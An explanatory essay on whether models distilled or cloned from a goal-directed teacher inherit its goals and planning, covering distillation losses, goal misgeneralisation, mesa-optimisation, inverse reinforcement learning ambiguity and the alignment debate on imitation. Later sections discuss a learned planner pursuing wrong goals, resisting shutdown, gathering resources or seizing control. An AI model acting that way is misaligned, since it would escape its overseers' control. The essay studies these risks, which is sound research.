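# Does a model trained to imitate a goal-directed teacher inherit its goals and its reasoning?

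## What it means for a student model to copy a teacher

Knowledge distillation trains one machine learning model, the student, to predict the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it mainly to save money, because a large model is slow and expensive to run and a small student can often do nearly as well on the same tasks. The related practice of imitation learning trains a program to act as an expert does, where the expert may be a human driver or a slow algorithm. In both methods, the training data record what the teacher or expert did but not the reasons for it.

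The omission matters most when the teacher has a goal. Suppose the teacher is a program that navigates mazes to reach a coin. At each position, it searches the possible routes, finds the shortest one, and takes the first step. A developer runs the program on thousands of mazes, records each position and the move the program made there, and trains a neural network to predict the moves. The network can now get through mazes too. It may have acquired the program's goal, or its way of planning, or only a set of habits that happen to lead to coins. These possibilities are hard to tell apart because the coin is in the top right corner of every training maze.

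### The two losses

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, so as to lower a loss, which measures how badly the network's predictions fit their targets. Behaviour cloning is the simplest version. It needs only recorded pairs of a situation s and an action a, which Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, describe as the original form of guidance in imitation learning. The student assigns a probability q(a | s) to each action it could take, and the loss is the average negative log-likelihood of the actions that the teacher took:

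L = −(1/N) Σ log q(aᵢ | sᵢ)

If the student gave the recorded move a probability of 1, its loss on that example is 0. At a probability of 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. The same formula applies to language models, where the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. Fine-tuning a model on text that another model wrote is therefore behaviour cloning.

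The distillation loss draws on more of what the teacher computes. A network that chooses among options usually gives each one a score, called a logit, and converts the scores z into probabilities with a function called the softmax:

p(a) = exp(zₐ / T) / Σ exp(z / T)

T is the temperature. It normally equals 1, and higher values spread the probability more evenly. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, raised the temperature of the teacher's outputs and trained the student, at the same temperature, to match them. The usual measure of the mismatch between the teacher's softened probabilities p and the student's q is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

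KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log( p(a) / q(a) )

It equals zero only when the two agree on every option. Hinton and colleagues wrote their loss as a cross-entropy, which differs from this expression only by a constant that the student cannot affect (Song and Zheng, 2026, *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*). Raising the temperature T shrinks the gradients, which determine how training changes the weights, by a factor of T², so Hinton and colleagues multiplied the loss by T² to compensate. When correct answers are available, developers often add an ordinary loss on those answers. *KDExplainer* (2021) writes the combined loss as a weighted sum of the two terms.

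The maze shows what the softened probabilities add. Suppose the program is at a junction where it can go right, up or left. The coin is 4 steps away by the right-hand path, 6 by the upper path and 8 by the left-hand path, counting only routes that never revisit a square. For each move, the program outputs the negative of the number of steps as the logit.

| First move | Steps to the coin | Teacher's probability, T = 1 | Teacher's probability, T = 2 | One recorded answer |
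|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 4 | 0.867 | 0.665 | 1 |
| Up | 6 | 0.117 | 0.245 | 0 |
| Left | 8 | 0.016 | 0.090 | 0 |

Suppose one student reproduces the teacher's probabilities exactly and another swaps those for "up" and "left". If the recorded answer is "right", behaviour cloning gives both a loss of 0.14 and cannot distinguish them. The KL divergence at T = 2 is zero for the first student and 0.155 for the second, or 0.62 after multiplying by T². The soft targets contain the ranking of the two worse moves and the number of steps each one wastes, since the logarithm of 0.867/0.117 is 2. Hinton and colleagues showed that at high temperatures distillation amounts to matching the teacher's logits directly, provided each set of logits averages zero, which in this maze means learning how much longer each wrong turn makes the journey.

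Hard answers can carry the same information, but it takes many more of them. If the program drew its moves at random from the T = 1 probabilities and the developer recorded this junction a thousand times, about 867 of the records would be "right", 117 "up" and 16 "left", and the student with the lowest average loss would again be the accurate one. But most situations appear only once in a dataset. And if the program always takes its best move, recording it repeatedly reveals nothing about the probabilities it gives the other moves.

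Hinton and colleagues measured how much this extra information helps on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large network's soft targets, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the images used to train the student. The student got 133 of the 1,010 test 3s wrong, mostly because a single constant, the bias for the class "3", was much too low. Once the researchers raised it, the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s. The teacher's probabilities on images of other digits had evidently conveyed what a 3 looks like. So a student can learn from its teacher how to handle kinds of input that were missing from its own training. But a digit classifier has no goal to pass on, and the experiment did not look at how either network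 reached its answers.

### Who chooses the situations

In soft distillation, the teacher supplies its full probabilities at every step of a fixed set of examples, which the developer chose or the teacher generated. In hard distillation, the teacher writes an answer and the student trains on it by negative log-likelihood, as it would on human text. The teacher supplies one sampled output per question, and it also determines the situations the student trains on, because the student learns to continue sentences the teacher began. Hard distillation doesn't require the teacher's probabilities, so a developer who can reach a rival's model only through its written answers has to use this method or build some other signal from text.

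Both methods leave the student unprepared for its own mistakes. The navigation program never enters a dead end, so its records contain no example of getting out of one. A student that takes one wrong turn faces situations its training did not cover, and may remain in them. Song and Zheng trace the problem to earlier work on imitation learning. That work showed that if a student has a small error rate ε in the teacher's situations, its total error can, in the worst case, grow as ε times the square of the number of steps, because an early mistake can cause errors at every later step.

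On-policy distillation deals with this by letting the student produce the text or the moves while the teacher scores them. In *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) had small language models write answers, then trained them to match the teacher's next-token probabilities at every point in those answers. Across students of different sizes, the gains were 2.1 times those from standard distillation on summarisation, 1.7 times on translation and 1.9 times on arithmetic problems. But the teacher's scores have limits. Song and Zheng report that in mathematical reasoning, a fixed teacher continues a text less accurately the more of it the student has written, because the teacher is working from mistakes it would not have made.

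"On-policy" describes where the situations come from, so on-policy training can also use soft targets. The Chinese company DeepSeek combined the two when training the model described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, then distilled more than ten of them into one student, using each teacher's probabilities over the whole vocabulary. DeepSeek used the KL divergence in the opposite direction, KL(q ‖ p), which mainly penalises a student for giving weight to options that the teacher gives low probability.

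On-policy distillation changes two things that affect what a student inherits. The student never trains on anything the teacher wrote, so the teacher can influence it only through the scores. *Imprinting* (2026) describes an experiment that uses this arrangement to test whether a disposition can transfer without any teacher-written text. The teacher also corrects the student in many more situations, though the additional situations are not always more informative. In the maze, an on-policy student would wander into dead ends and learn how the program leaves them, but the coin would still be in the top right corner every time.

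### Optimisers and things that resemble them

Whether the network has the program's goal depends on what having a goal means. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a strict definition of a related idea, the optimiser. A system is an optimiser if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. The navigation program is an optimiser because it compares routes by their distance to the coin.

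On this definition, behaviour alone cannot make something an optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very well but runs no search and represents no objective. Its designer did the optimising. Similarly, most image classifiers do no optimising themselves, though training has optimised them for low error.

A trained network could still be an optimiser itself, and Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser. The training algorithm is then the base optimiser, which selects weights by the base objective, and the network selects its own outputs by a mesa-objective, which can differ from the base objective. In imitation, the base objective is only to predict the teacher. A network that copied the navigation program perfectly, including its search, would therefore be a mesa-optimiser with the objective of reaching the coin,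 even though that objective appears nowhere in its loss.

Hubinger and colleagues also define a looser notion, the behavioural objective, which is the goal an ideal observer would infer from a system's behaviour by inverse reinforcement learning. This method works backwards from actions to the reward that would explain them. Everything has a behavioural objective in this sense, even a bottle cap, whose objective is trivially to act like a bottle cap. The notion is useful when a simple goal predicts what a system will do in untested situations. In their example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it might go to the doors, go to the red objects, or fail.

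Their analysis assumes that a system which searches will have a coherent objective, but they acknowledge that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one. If search is not necessary, a network could reliably head for coins in every kind of maze without planning. That possibility is a good reason to treat a student's goal and its internal procedure as separate questions.

### Three kinds of match

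A behavioural match means the student gives the same outputs as the teacher on inputs like those it trained on. To check for one, a developer counts how often the network's move agrees with the program's in new mazes with the coin in its usual corner. Both losses measure only this kind of match.

A student shares its teacher's goal if it pursues what the teacher pursues in new situations where other explanations of the training data predict something else. A thousand new mazes with the coin in the usual corner would not test this, because a network that simply heads for that corner would pass all of them. Moving the coin to the bottom left does test it, since the teacher program still goes to the coin while a corner-seeking network goes to the empty corner. A network that wanders around the altered maze may have the right goal but too little skill, or it may have no real goal. Going quickly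 to the empty corner is much better evidence of a different goal.

A mechanism match means that the student reaches its outputs by the same internal procedure as the teacher. Evidence for it has to come from intervening on the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. A researcher might find the activations that encode the coin's position, change them to encode a different position, and see whether the network then makes the move the program would make with the coin there. To show that the network plans, the researcher would have to do the same for squares further along the route. Being able to read the information off the activations is not enough, because a network may compute something and never use it.

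A network can match the program in one of these ways without matching it in the others. One network might agree with the program on ordinary mazes only because it has stored thousands of local rules about wall patterns. Another might run the same search but look for a route to the top right corner instead of the coin. It would share nearly all of the program's mechanism, yet it would still go to the corner if someone moved the coin. A third might go to the coin wherever it lay by estimating distances directly instead of searching, so it would share the program's goal but not its mechanism.

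When Hinton and colleagues introduced distillation, they proposed thinking of a model's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, independent of the particular weights that implement it. That idea allows a small network to replace a large one, or the average of ten networks. They were not trying to reproduce the teacher's mechanism, and by their standard a student can succeed completely while working quite differently inside.

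### Why the question has become practical

Training on other models' outputs is now routine. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillation as a widely used and legitimate way for leading AI companies to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. It also accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting more than 16 million exchanges from Anthropic's model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Reuters reports that training on other models' outputs has moved from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use, based on its review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents.

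The teachers have also changed, and now include agents, systems that use tools and work through a task over many steps. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses*, by Luo, Wang and colleagues, reviews methods for passing on agents' abilities. A record of an agent repairing software is much more like the navigation program's moves than like a label on a photograph, because it shows a system working towards a goal. If students copy the teacher's goals as well as its steps, a flaw in one teacher could spread to many models whose developers never saw it. If they copy only the steps, a developer who distils a well-behaved teacher cannot assume that the student will behave well in circumstances the data did not cover.

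### What different evidence can establish

Theory can show which goals fit a given set of demonstrations equally well, as the coin and the corner do, and therefore when the data alone cannot produce a goal match. It is less informative about which of the fitting explanations a real network will learn. The most similar evidence to the maze example on that question comes from networks trained to reproduce the results of a search, for instance in chess. Researchers know exactly which procedure the teacher followed, so they can look inside the student for look-ahead, meaning an internal representation of future moves that causally affects the present one. This evidence bears on behavioural and mechanism match but rarely tests a goal match, because the aim of a board game does not vary.

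Some student models also train on reasoning traces, the intermediate steps that a teacher language model writes before its answer. Experimenters can alter these steps to test whether the student learned the procedure the steps describe or mainly their form. But the written steps are still outputs, and the teacher may have reached its answer another way, so a student that reproduces them faithfully has shown only a behavioural match. Researchers can go further by comparing the internals of the two models directly. They look for circuits, small sets of network components that carry out a particular computation, and can establish a mechanism match if the same intervention has the same effect in both models.

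In other experiments, researchers plant a known trait in the teacher, such as a preference or a tendency to misbehave, and compare its students with those of a teacher without the trait. The comparison can show that distillation caused the transfer, even when the training data look unrelated to the trait. Transfer through such data is called subliminal learning. But a trait need not be a goal. A student that names the teacher's favourite animal has shown a disposition to give that answer, and only tests in new situations could show that it pursues anything. Production models offer evidence at full scale, but with very little control. Their developers seldom publish everything that went into training, so when two models share a habit, the cause may be distillation, the same web pages or similar methods.

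## What imitation data can and cannot settle about a teacher's goal

A student's loss depends only on the situations in its training data. Write d(s) for the probability that a situation s appears there, p for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's. With unlimited data, the behaviour-cloning loss is, up to a constant,

Σ d(s) · KL( p(· | s) ‖ q(· | s) )

A situation with d(s) = 0 adds nothing to this sum, whatever the student does in it. Two students can therefore reach the lowest possible loss and still disagree everywhere outside the training distribution. More data from the same source doesn't distinguish them. In the maze, a million more recordings with the coin in the top right corner would leave the coin-seeking and corner-seeking networks with exactly the same loss.

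When several functions fit the data equally well, which one the model learns depends on the training method's inductive bias, its tendency to arrive at some functions rather than others. Many arguments about imitation assume that this bias favours simple functions. A small example shows how much the choice of function then depends on simplicity.

### The price of a coin in bits

In a simpler game than the maze, the player moves left or right along a level, and the teacher always moves towards a coin. The coin lies to the right in all but 10 of the 100,000 situations in the data. In those 10, the player has overshot the coin and the teacher turns back.

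One student gives a probability of 0.99 to whichever move leads towards the coin, and another gives 0.99 to moving right in every situation. Their predictions are identical in 99,990 of 100,000 situations. In each of the other 10, the coin-seeking student gives the teacher's move 0.99 and the right-moving student gives it 0.01, so the right-moving student's loss is higher by log₂(0.99/0.01), or about 6.6 bits. The total difference is about 66 bits. Averaged over all 100,000 situations, it is about 0.0007 bits, which a developer watching the average loss would hardly notice.

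Now suppose that the learner weights each candidate by 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of its shortest description, and multiplies that weight by the probability the candidate gives to the data. If the coin-seeker takes ΔK more bits to describe, the odds in its favour are

2^(66.3 − ΔK)

The learner rates the coin-seeker as more probable only if recognising a coin and comparing positions takes fewer than 66 extra bits (ΔK < 66), about the size of eight characters of plain text. At ΔK = 50 the odds are about 80,000 to 1 for the coin-seeker, and at ΔK = 80 they are about 13,000 to 1 against it. The threshold depends on the probability the students give their favoured moves, and is 32 bits at a probability of 0.9 and 100 bits at 0.999.

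A student could also move right in general and memorise the 10 exceptions. Specifying which 10 of the 100,000 situations are exceptions takes about 144 bits, which is more than memorising them saves at these probabilities. But if the player happened to be facing a wall in all 10, the rule "turn back at walls" might take fewer bits than either memorising the exceptions or recognising coins, and it would fit just as well. A student can therefore do better than the always-right rule without being a coin-seeker.

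Gradient descent does not literally compare description lengths, and nobody knows how many bits it takes to specify "coin" in the terms natural to a given network. But in real training too, the number of situations in which the candidate goals lead to different moves matters far more than the size of the dataset. If the coin-seeker took 1,000 extra bits to describe, 151 such situations would offset them, but no number of situations in which the goals lead to the same move would.

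### Goal misgeneralisation

In goal misgeneralisation, a trained system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues gave the standard demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the far right end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but they usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in some of the training levels made the failure less common, as we would expect from the calculation above.

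Later that year, Shah and colleagues collected further cases in *Goal Misgeneralization*, including one that directly involves imitation. An agent earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and it trained alongside an expert that knew the order. It learned to follow the expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following and incurred penalties.

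Both groups trained their agents on a reward, not on a teacher's recorded moves, so these results don't measure what behaviour cloning does. They show that real networks, given data that fit two goals, can learn the one their designers did not intend. A cloned student faces the same ambiguity with less information to resolve it, because its loss does not include the reward.

### When the student's own mistakes create new situations

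Even if nobody moves the coin, a student's own errors take it into situations its teacher never met. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the exact form of the quadratic bound mentioned in the previous section, which Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Suppose the task lasts T steps, each step costs at most 1, and the student errs with probability ε in the situations the teacher encounters. Then

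student's cost ≤ teacher's cost + T²ε

With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, a student that is right 99.9% of the time could incur 10 units of extra cost. The extra cost does grow this fast for some tasks, so no better bound holds in general from ε alone.

Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It begins with ordinary cloning. The student then acts for itself, the teacher labels every situation the student reached with the move it would have made there, and the student retrains on all the data collected so far. The cycle repeats. After enough rounds, one of the resulting students satisfies

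student's cost ≤ teacher's cost + uTε + a constant

Here ε is the error of the best available policy on all the situations gathered, and u is the most harm one wrong move can do if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. At the maze junction described earlier, the worst move wasted 4 steps. If that is typical, the term that grows with T comes to 0.4 instead of 10. If a wrong move sends the player over a cliff, u may be as large as T, and the advantage disappears. Ross and colleagues tested the method on Super Mario Bros., with a near-optimal planner as the teacher and a student that received only features of the screen image. The method outperformed earlier imitation methods.

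For more than a decade the T² bound supported the view that cloning from fixed recordings is inherently worse than letting the student act. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this is often untrue of students trained with the logarithmic loss, the one given in the previous section. The older analysis bounded the rate of individual errors and then asked how far each could spread. Foster and colleagues instead bounded the chance that the student departs from the teacher at all during a whole run. If the teacher always makes the same move in the same situation, that chance is the same whichever of the two is in control, because both see identical situations until they first disagree. The result is

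teacher's reward − student's reward ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where n is the number of recorded runs, R the most reward a run can earn, |Π| the number of policies the student could have learned, and δ the probability that the bound fails. The length of the task does not appear. If the logarithm equals 100, the developer records 10,000 runs and the only reward is 1 for reaching the coin, the student's success rate falls at most 8 percentage points short of the teacher's, however long the mazes are. If every step earns a reward, R grows with T and the shortfall grows linearly instead of quadratically. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the researchers found that cloned students did no worse on longer tasks.

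The result assumes that the teacher is deterministic, that the student can represent the teacher's policy exactly, and that the student reuses the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does. Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions, no on-policy method can improve on this rate. But when the teacher chooses at random, the number of runs needed can again grow with the square of the task's length. Language models normally sample their words, so a developer who distils one cannot assume the better bound holds.

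A student may also be too small to represent its teacher's policy. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that such a student has to interact with its environment, because it must make some mistakes and the recordings of the teacher don't show which ones have serious consequences. The paper gives the example of a humanoid robot that can complete a backflip from the halfway point but cannot reach that point, so copying the teacher's moves from there onwards doesn't help it.

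All of these bounds concern behaviour in the environment that produced the recordings. Foster and colleagues' guarantee holds for whatever reward the teacher was pursuing, whether reaching the coin or reaching the corner, so a student can satisfy it fully without sharing the teacher's goal. On-policy training can still help identify the goal by producing situations where the candidate goals call for different actions. In the left-right game, if an always-right student ran past a coin, the teacher would tell it to turn back, and each such correction would be 6.6 bits of evidence against the always-right rule. No such corrections occur in the maze, because its coin never moves.

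### What a complete record would leave open

A student that matched the teacher's policy would act as the teacher does in every possible situation. But a researcher who knew that policy perfectly might still be unable to identify the teacher's goal.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, found that any given policy is optimal under a large set of reward functions. The extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal. They proposed choosing a reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This heuristic is sensible, but the data don't imply it.

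Some of the ambiguity is harmless, such as whether every reward is doubled, and some of it disappears if the researcher can watch optimal behaviour in enough different environments. Moving the coin is an experiment of this kind. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, identified another ambiguity that remains in any number of environments if the researcher doesn't assume that the demonstrator is optimal. They describe a demonstrator by a reward R and a planner p, which can be any function that turns a reward into a policy. Behaviour reveals only the resulting policy, p(R). Any reward is compatible with any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and outputs that policy.

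The usual response to such results is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this doesn't work here. Applied to the maze program, their constructions give five explanations of exactly the same moves:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Searches for the best route | Positive for the coin |
| Searches for the worst route | Negative for the coin |
| Ignores the reward and follows a fixed policy | Zero everywhere |
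| Takes the move with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each move the program makes, 0 for others |
| Takes the move with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each move the program makes, 0 for others |

An explanation's planner and reward together determine the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the policy. The last three explanations need only the policy and a few extra instructions, which puts them close to the minimum length. The second differs from the first by two minus signs, so the two are almost equally long. A preference for short descriptions therefore cannot distinguish a demonstrator that wants the coin from one that hates it and chooses the actions that serve its goal worst.

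Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the correct explanation of human behaviour is much longer than the degenerate ones because it has to specify every human bias and its strength. This argument is weaker for a software teacher. The maze program has no biases, and "search for the coin" may well be the shortest account of what it does. Its developers can also read its code. But the mirror-image explanation is just as short, and a teacher that is itself a large neural network has no readable code.

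A planner that seeks coins and one that avoids the opposite of coins act identically in every maze, so we don't need to tell them apart to predict whether the student will go to the coin when someone moves it. The difference matters when someone extracts the reward and gives it to a more capable planner, or when later training changes how the student plans but not the reward. In those cases, a reward with the wrong sign would reverse the outcome. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring a reward requires "normative assumptions", beliefs about what counts as a plausible goal or a reasonable way to pursue one, which people apply to each other without noticing.

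A goal can be far simpler than the behaviour it produces, and a student trained to maximise likelihood can then fail to learn the goal even when the data are sufficient. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows this for questions that have many correct answers. With 100 questions and 10 correct answers to each, a teacher could limit itself to any of about 2^1000 combinations of correct answers and never be wrong. Maximising the likelihood of the recorded answers trains the student to match the teacher's particular choices. Joshi and colleagues proved that such a student can fail to learn to answer correctly even when the rule for what is correct comes from a small set of candidates. They also constructed a different learner that succeeds with the same data, and the number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate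 rules.

### The same behaviour from a table

Behaviour also doesn't determine the procedure that produces it. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that can hold any typed conversation of up to an hour by looking up its replies. Only finitely many conversations can be typed in an hour, and Block imagined programmers listing all those in which one party's remarks are always sensible, perhaps by asking what a particular aunt would reply. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with the conversation so far, picks one and prints its next line.

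Block's machine responds sensibly to anything without working out its responses, because its programmers did the thinking beforehand. Block concluded that the machine has no intelligence of its own and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it is produced. He compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

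An agent that looked up its moves in a table listing the right move for every maze, coin position and player position would go to the coin wherever it was placed. It would pass every test of whether its goal matched the teacher's without ever searching for a move. Whoever filled in the table would have done that searching, as a teacher does when it labels data for a student.

Such tables could not physically be built. An interrogator who types 500 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 has 10^2000 possible inputs, and the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Block was attacking a definition of intelligence, so he needed only a machine that was possible in principle. A trained network has a limited number of weights, so a practical argument depends on which procedures can fit in them.

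### Why a short search might beat a table

*Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues) gives the general argument for expecting training to produce optimisers. Many tasks require complicated behaviour, training tends to favour compact solutions, and a search procedure is a compact way to produce complicated behaviour. For example, a network can store a method for finding routes through mazes instead of storing a route for each maze.

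By a rough estimate, a search program is a shorter description of the teacher's moves than a lookup table only when the moves cover enough mazes or coin positions. In a 20-by-20 maze with a fixed coin, a complete table lists one move for each of the other 399 squares. A choice among four moves takes 2 bits, so the table takes 798 bits. A simple search program of 1,000 characters takes about 8,000 bits, ten times as many. For a thousand such mazes, the table is about a hundred times longer than the program. If the coin can be anywhere, the table for a single maze grows to about 319,000 bits, so the program is already shorter.

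Hubinger and colleagues express the effect of variety in a small model. Training has P bits of optimisation to spend and the environment has N kinds of instance, each needing a different policy. Giving the network the ability to do x bits of optimisation for itself costs f(x), and the rest of the budget goes into tuning its behaviour, spread evenly over the instances. Each instance then receives

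(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 10,000 bits, and the ability to contribute 20 bits at run time uses 2,000 of those bits. With 10 kinds of instance, pure tuning supplies 1,000 bits to each kind, while the network that can search supplies 820. With 1,000 kinds, pure tuning supplies 10 bits to each, while the network that can search supplies 28. This toy model assumes that instances share nothing that a simple rule could exploit.

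The main weakness of the compression argument is that search has to be simpler than every other compact procedure, as well as simpler than a lookup table. The rule "head for the top right and follow the wall when blocked" is much shorter than a search program and may be enough for most mazes. A network could also learn to estimate distances to the coin without comparing any routes. The case for search is strongest where such shortcuts fail and the teacher's moves depend on fine details of the situation. David Krueger has taken the argument further, suggesting that optimal planning is simpler than human planning.

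Compression also does little to determine which goal the model learns. A program that searches for the corner is about as short as one that searches for the coin, and possibly shorter, since it needs no description of a coin. If simplicity does produce a planner, whether it seeks the corner or the coin again depends on how many recorded situations there are in which the two goals lead to different actions.

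### What competence at many goals implies

Recent theorems about internal structure assume competence instead of simplicity. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of how its environment works. This world model is an estimate of P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

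Their environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent. Every state is reachable from every other, the rules never change, and the agent has at least two actions. The agent itself is deterministic. It receives a goal as an input, such as "reach this state, then that one", and for every goal made up of at most n successive sub-goals it must succeed at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent would. Under these conditions, anyone who can query the agent can recover each P with an error of at most

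√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof shows how to estimate a probability from the agent's choices. Suppose that moving right in a slippery maze succeeds 80% of the time. The experimenter gives the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways: by succeeding at most k times in 100 tries, or by succeeding more than k times in 100 tries. The agent's first action commits it to one of these options. A competent agent picks the likelier one, so as the experimenter raises k, the agent switches from "more than k" to "at most k" at around k = 80. The experimenter can estimate the probability from the value of k at which the agent switches. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the formula guarantees an estimate within 0.06 of the true probability.

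Richens and colleagues tested a version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's conditions, but the recovered models were still accurate on average. They were more accurate for agents that could manage longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomize their actions and cannot see the whole state. For agents that randomize, the result requires a failure rate below one half. The paper also shows that an agent need only be competent at a much smaller family of goals.

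The exception that matters for imitation is an agent that pursues only immediate results, which Richens and colleagues proved needs no world model. They constructed such an agent that acts optimally whatever the transition probabilities are, so its choices carry no information about them.

The theorem barely applies to a student that clones a coin-seeking program, because that student takes no goal as input and has shown competence at only one task. A language model that follows many different instructions comes closer to meeting the theorem's conditions, but the developer would still have to show that it succeeds at long new tasks. Matching the teacher's behaviour on the training data doesn't establish this. The theorem also takes the goal as given, so it can't be used to infer which goal a student would pursue if nobody supplied one.

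The theorem also does not rule out Block's table. A table listing the best action for every goal and history would satisfy it as well as any planner. Richens and colleagues recover the world model from the agent's choices, not its activations, and they state that the result does not show the agent using the model to plan. General competence implies that the information is present somewhere in the policy, but a mechanism match would require the student to use that information the way the teacher does.

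### One pass through the network

The compression argument leaves out running time, which is limited in a neural network. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers before producing an output. If each layer advanced a search by one square, a 12-layer network could not find a 40-step route.

A network can get around its fixed depth by working in parallel. If it combines short routes into longer ones, the length it can cover doubles each round, so six rounds are enough for routes of up to 64 steps. But in a maze of 400 squares, it would have to keep track of 79,800 pairs of squares at once. Look-ahead is therefore possible at fixed depth, but it requires a lot of parallel computation, which favors rules of thumb learned in training. Chess networks that choose a move in a single pass offer a direct test of whether look-ahead or rules of thumb predominate.

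Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to work against learned optimisers, and they speculate that the smallest or shallowest circuit that solves a problem is never an optimiser. They also point out that gradient descent improves a network in small steps, and half of a search algorithm may be useless, so training might never reach a search procedure even if it would be the best solution. But they argue that a system that can store intermediate results and return to them has more time to compute and is more likely to search. A language model can do this when it writes at length, because it runs a new pass for every token and each pass can read everything the earlier ones wrote.

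## The dispute over whether imitating a planner produces a dangerous planner

The arguments for learned search apply to many kinds of training. A teacher that plans gives a further reason to expect the student to plan, because the student may have to reconstruct the teacher's planning to predict its choices well. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have argued about the consequences since at least 2019. Most of them have in mind a student trained to imitate people. The danger they discuss is that the student plans so well, and for goals so different from what people want, that people lose control of it.

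### A planner without its teacher's limits

Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, gave a short argument with three steps:

1. A flexible model that favours simple explanations, trained to imitate human decisions, should arrive at a good approximation of the process behind those decisions, and that process involves planning.
2. The model probably won't arrive at exactly the right process.
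3. It might therefore plan towards the wrong ends. Such a planner is likely to have instrumental goals, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, because these help with almost any purpose.

Krueger's example is a person who plans only a limited number of steps ahead, or whose preferences have an upper bound, so that beyond some point having more adds nothing. The student might learn to plan but miss the limit. For example, a shopkeeper might order stock by thinking one month ahead. In most weeks, a one-month plan and an unlimited plan lead to the same order, so a student that orders whatever maximises long-run profit would predict the shopkeeper's past orders almost perfectly. If someone then put the student in charge of a larger business, it might buy out the only supplier, which the shopkeeper would never have considered.

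According to Krueger, the key feature of the teacher is that planning over a long horizon is a good model of how it makes decisions. The argument doesn't depend on the teacher being human, since a machine that searches for plans fits that description at least as well as a person does.

Krueger later clarified that the worry is about superhuman planning, which is presumably simpler, by most reasonable measures, than human planning, with its habits, lapses and limits. A learner biased toward short descriptions might therefore learn to plan better than its teacher. Krueger was unsure how serious the problem is, and pointed out that small mistakes in imitation might be harmless and that developers could train only models that cannot plan.

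### Can the student tell human plans from optimal ones?

Cohen and Hutter (2025) give the most detailed reply in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They first observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. A student that took control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person. Since training pushes the student to be indistinguishable from a person, they argue that anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to explain very carefully how that push fails. They restate six attempts to explain this, including Krueger's, and try to rebut each one.

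Cohen and Hutter argue against Krueger that a system clever enough to take over the world would also be clever enough to notice that people don't plan that way. Even the most painstaking human work, such as spending hours on the wording of a paper or making ever smaller computer chips, looks nothing like the behaviour of an agent that first seizes all available resources to be sure of success. They think Krueger's argument uses two different ideas of competence. For the theory to fit the human data, the student has to associate competence with ordinary good sense, but for the result to be dangerous, it has to associate competence with limitless optimisation.

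The earlier coin calculation shows why this reply is strong. At the same level of confidence, each time a person does something ordinary where an unlimited planner would have grabbed power, we gain 6.6 bits of evidence against the unlimited planner. Records of human life contain so many of these occasions that the evidence outweighs even a very long description of human limits.

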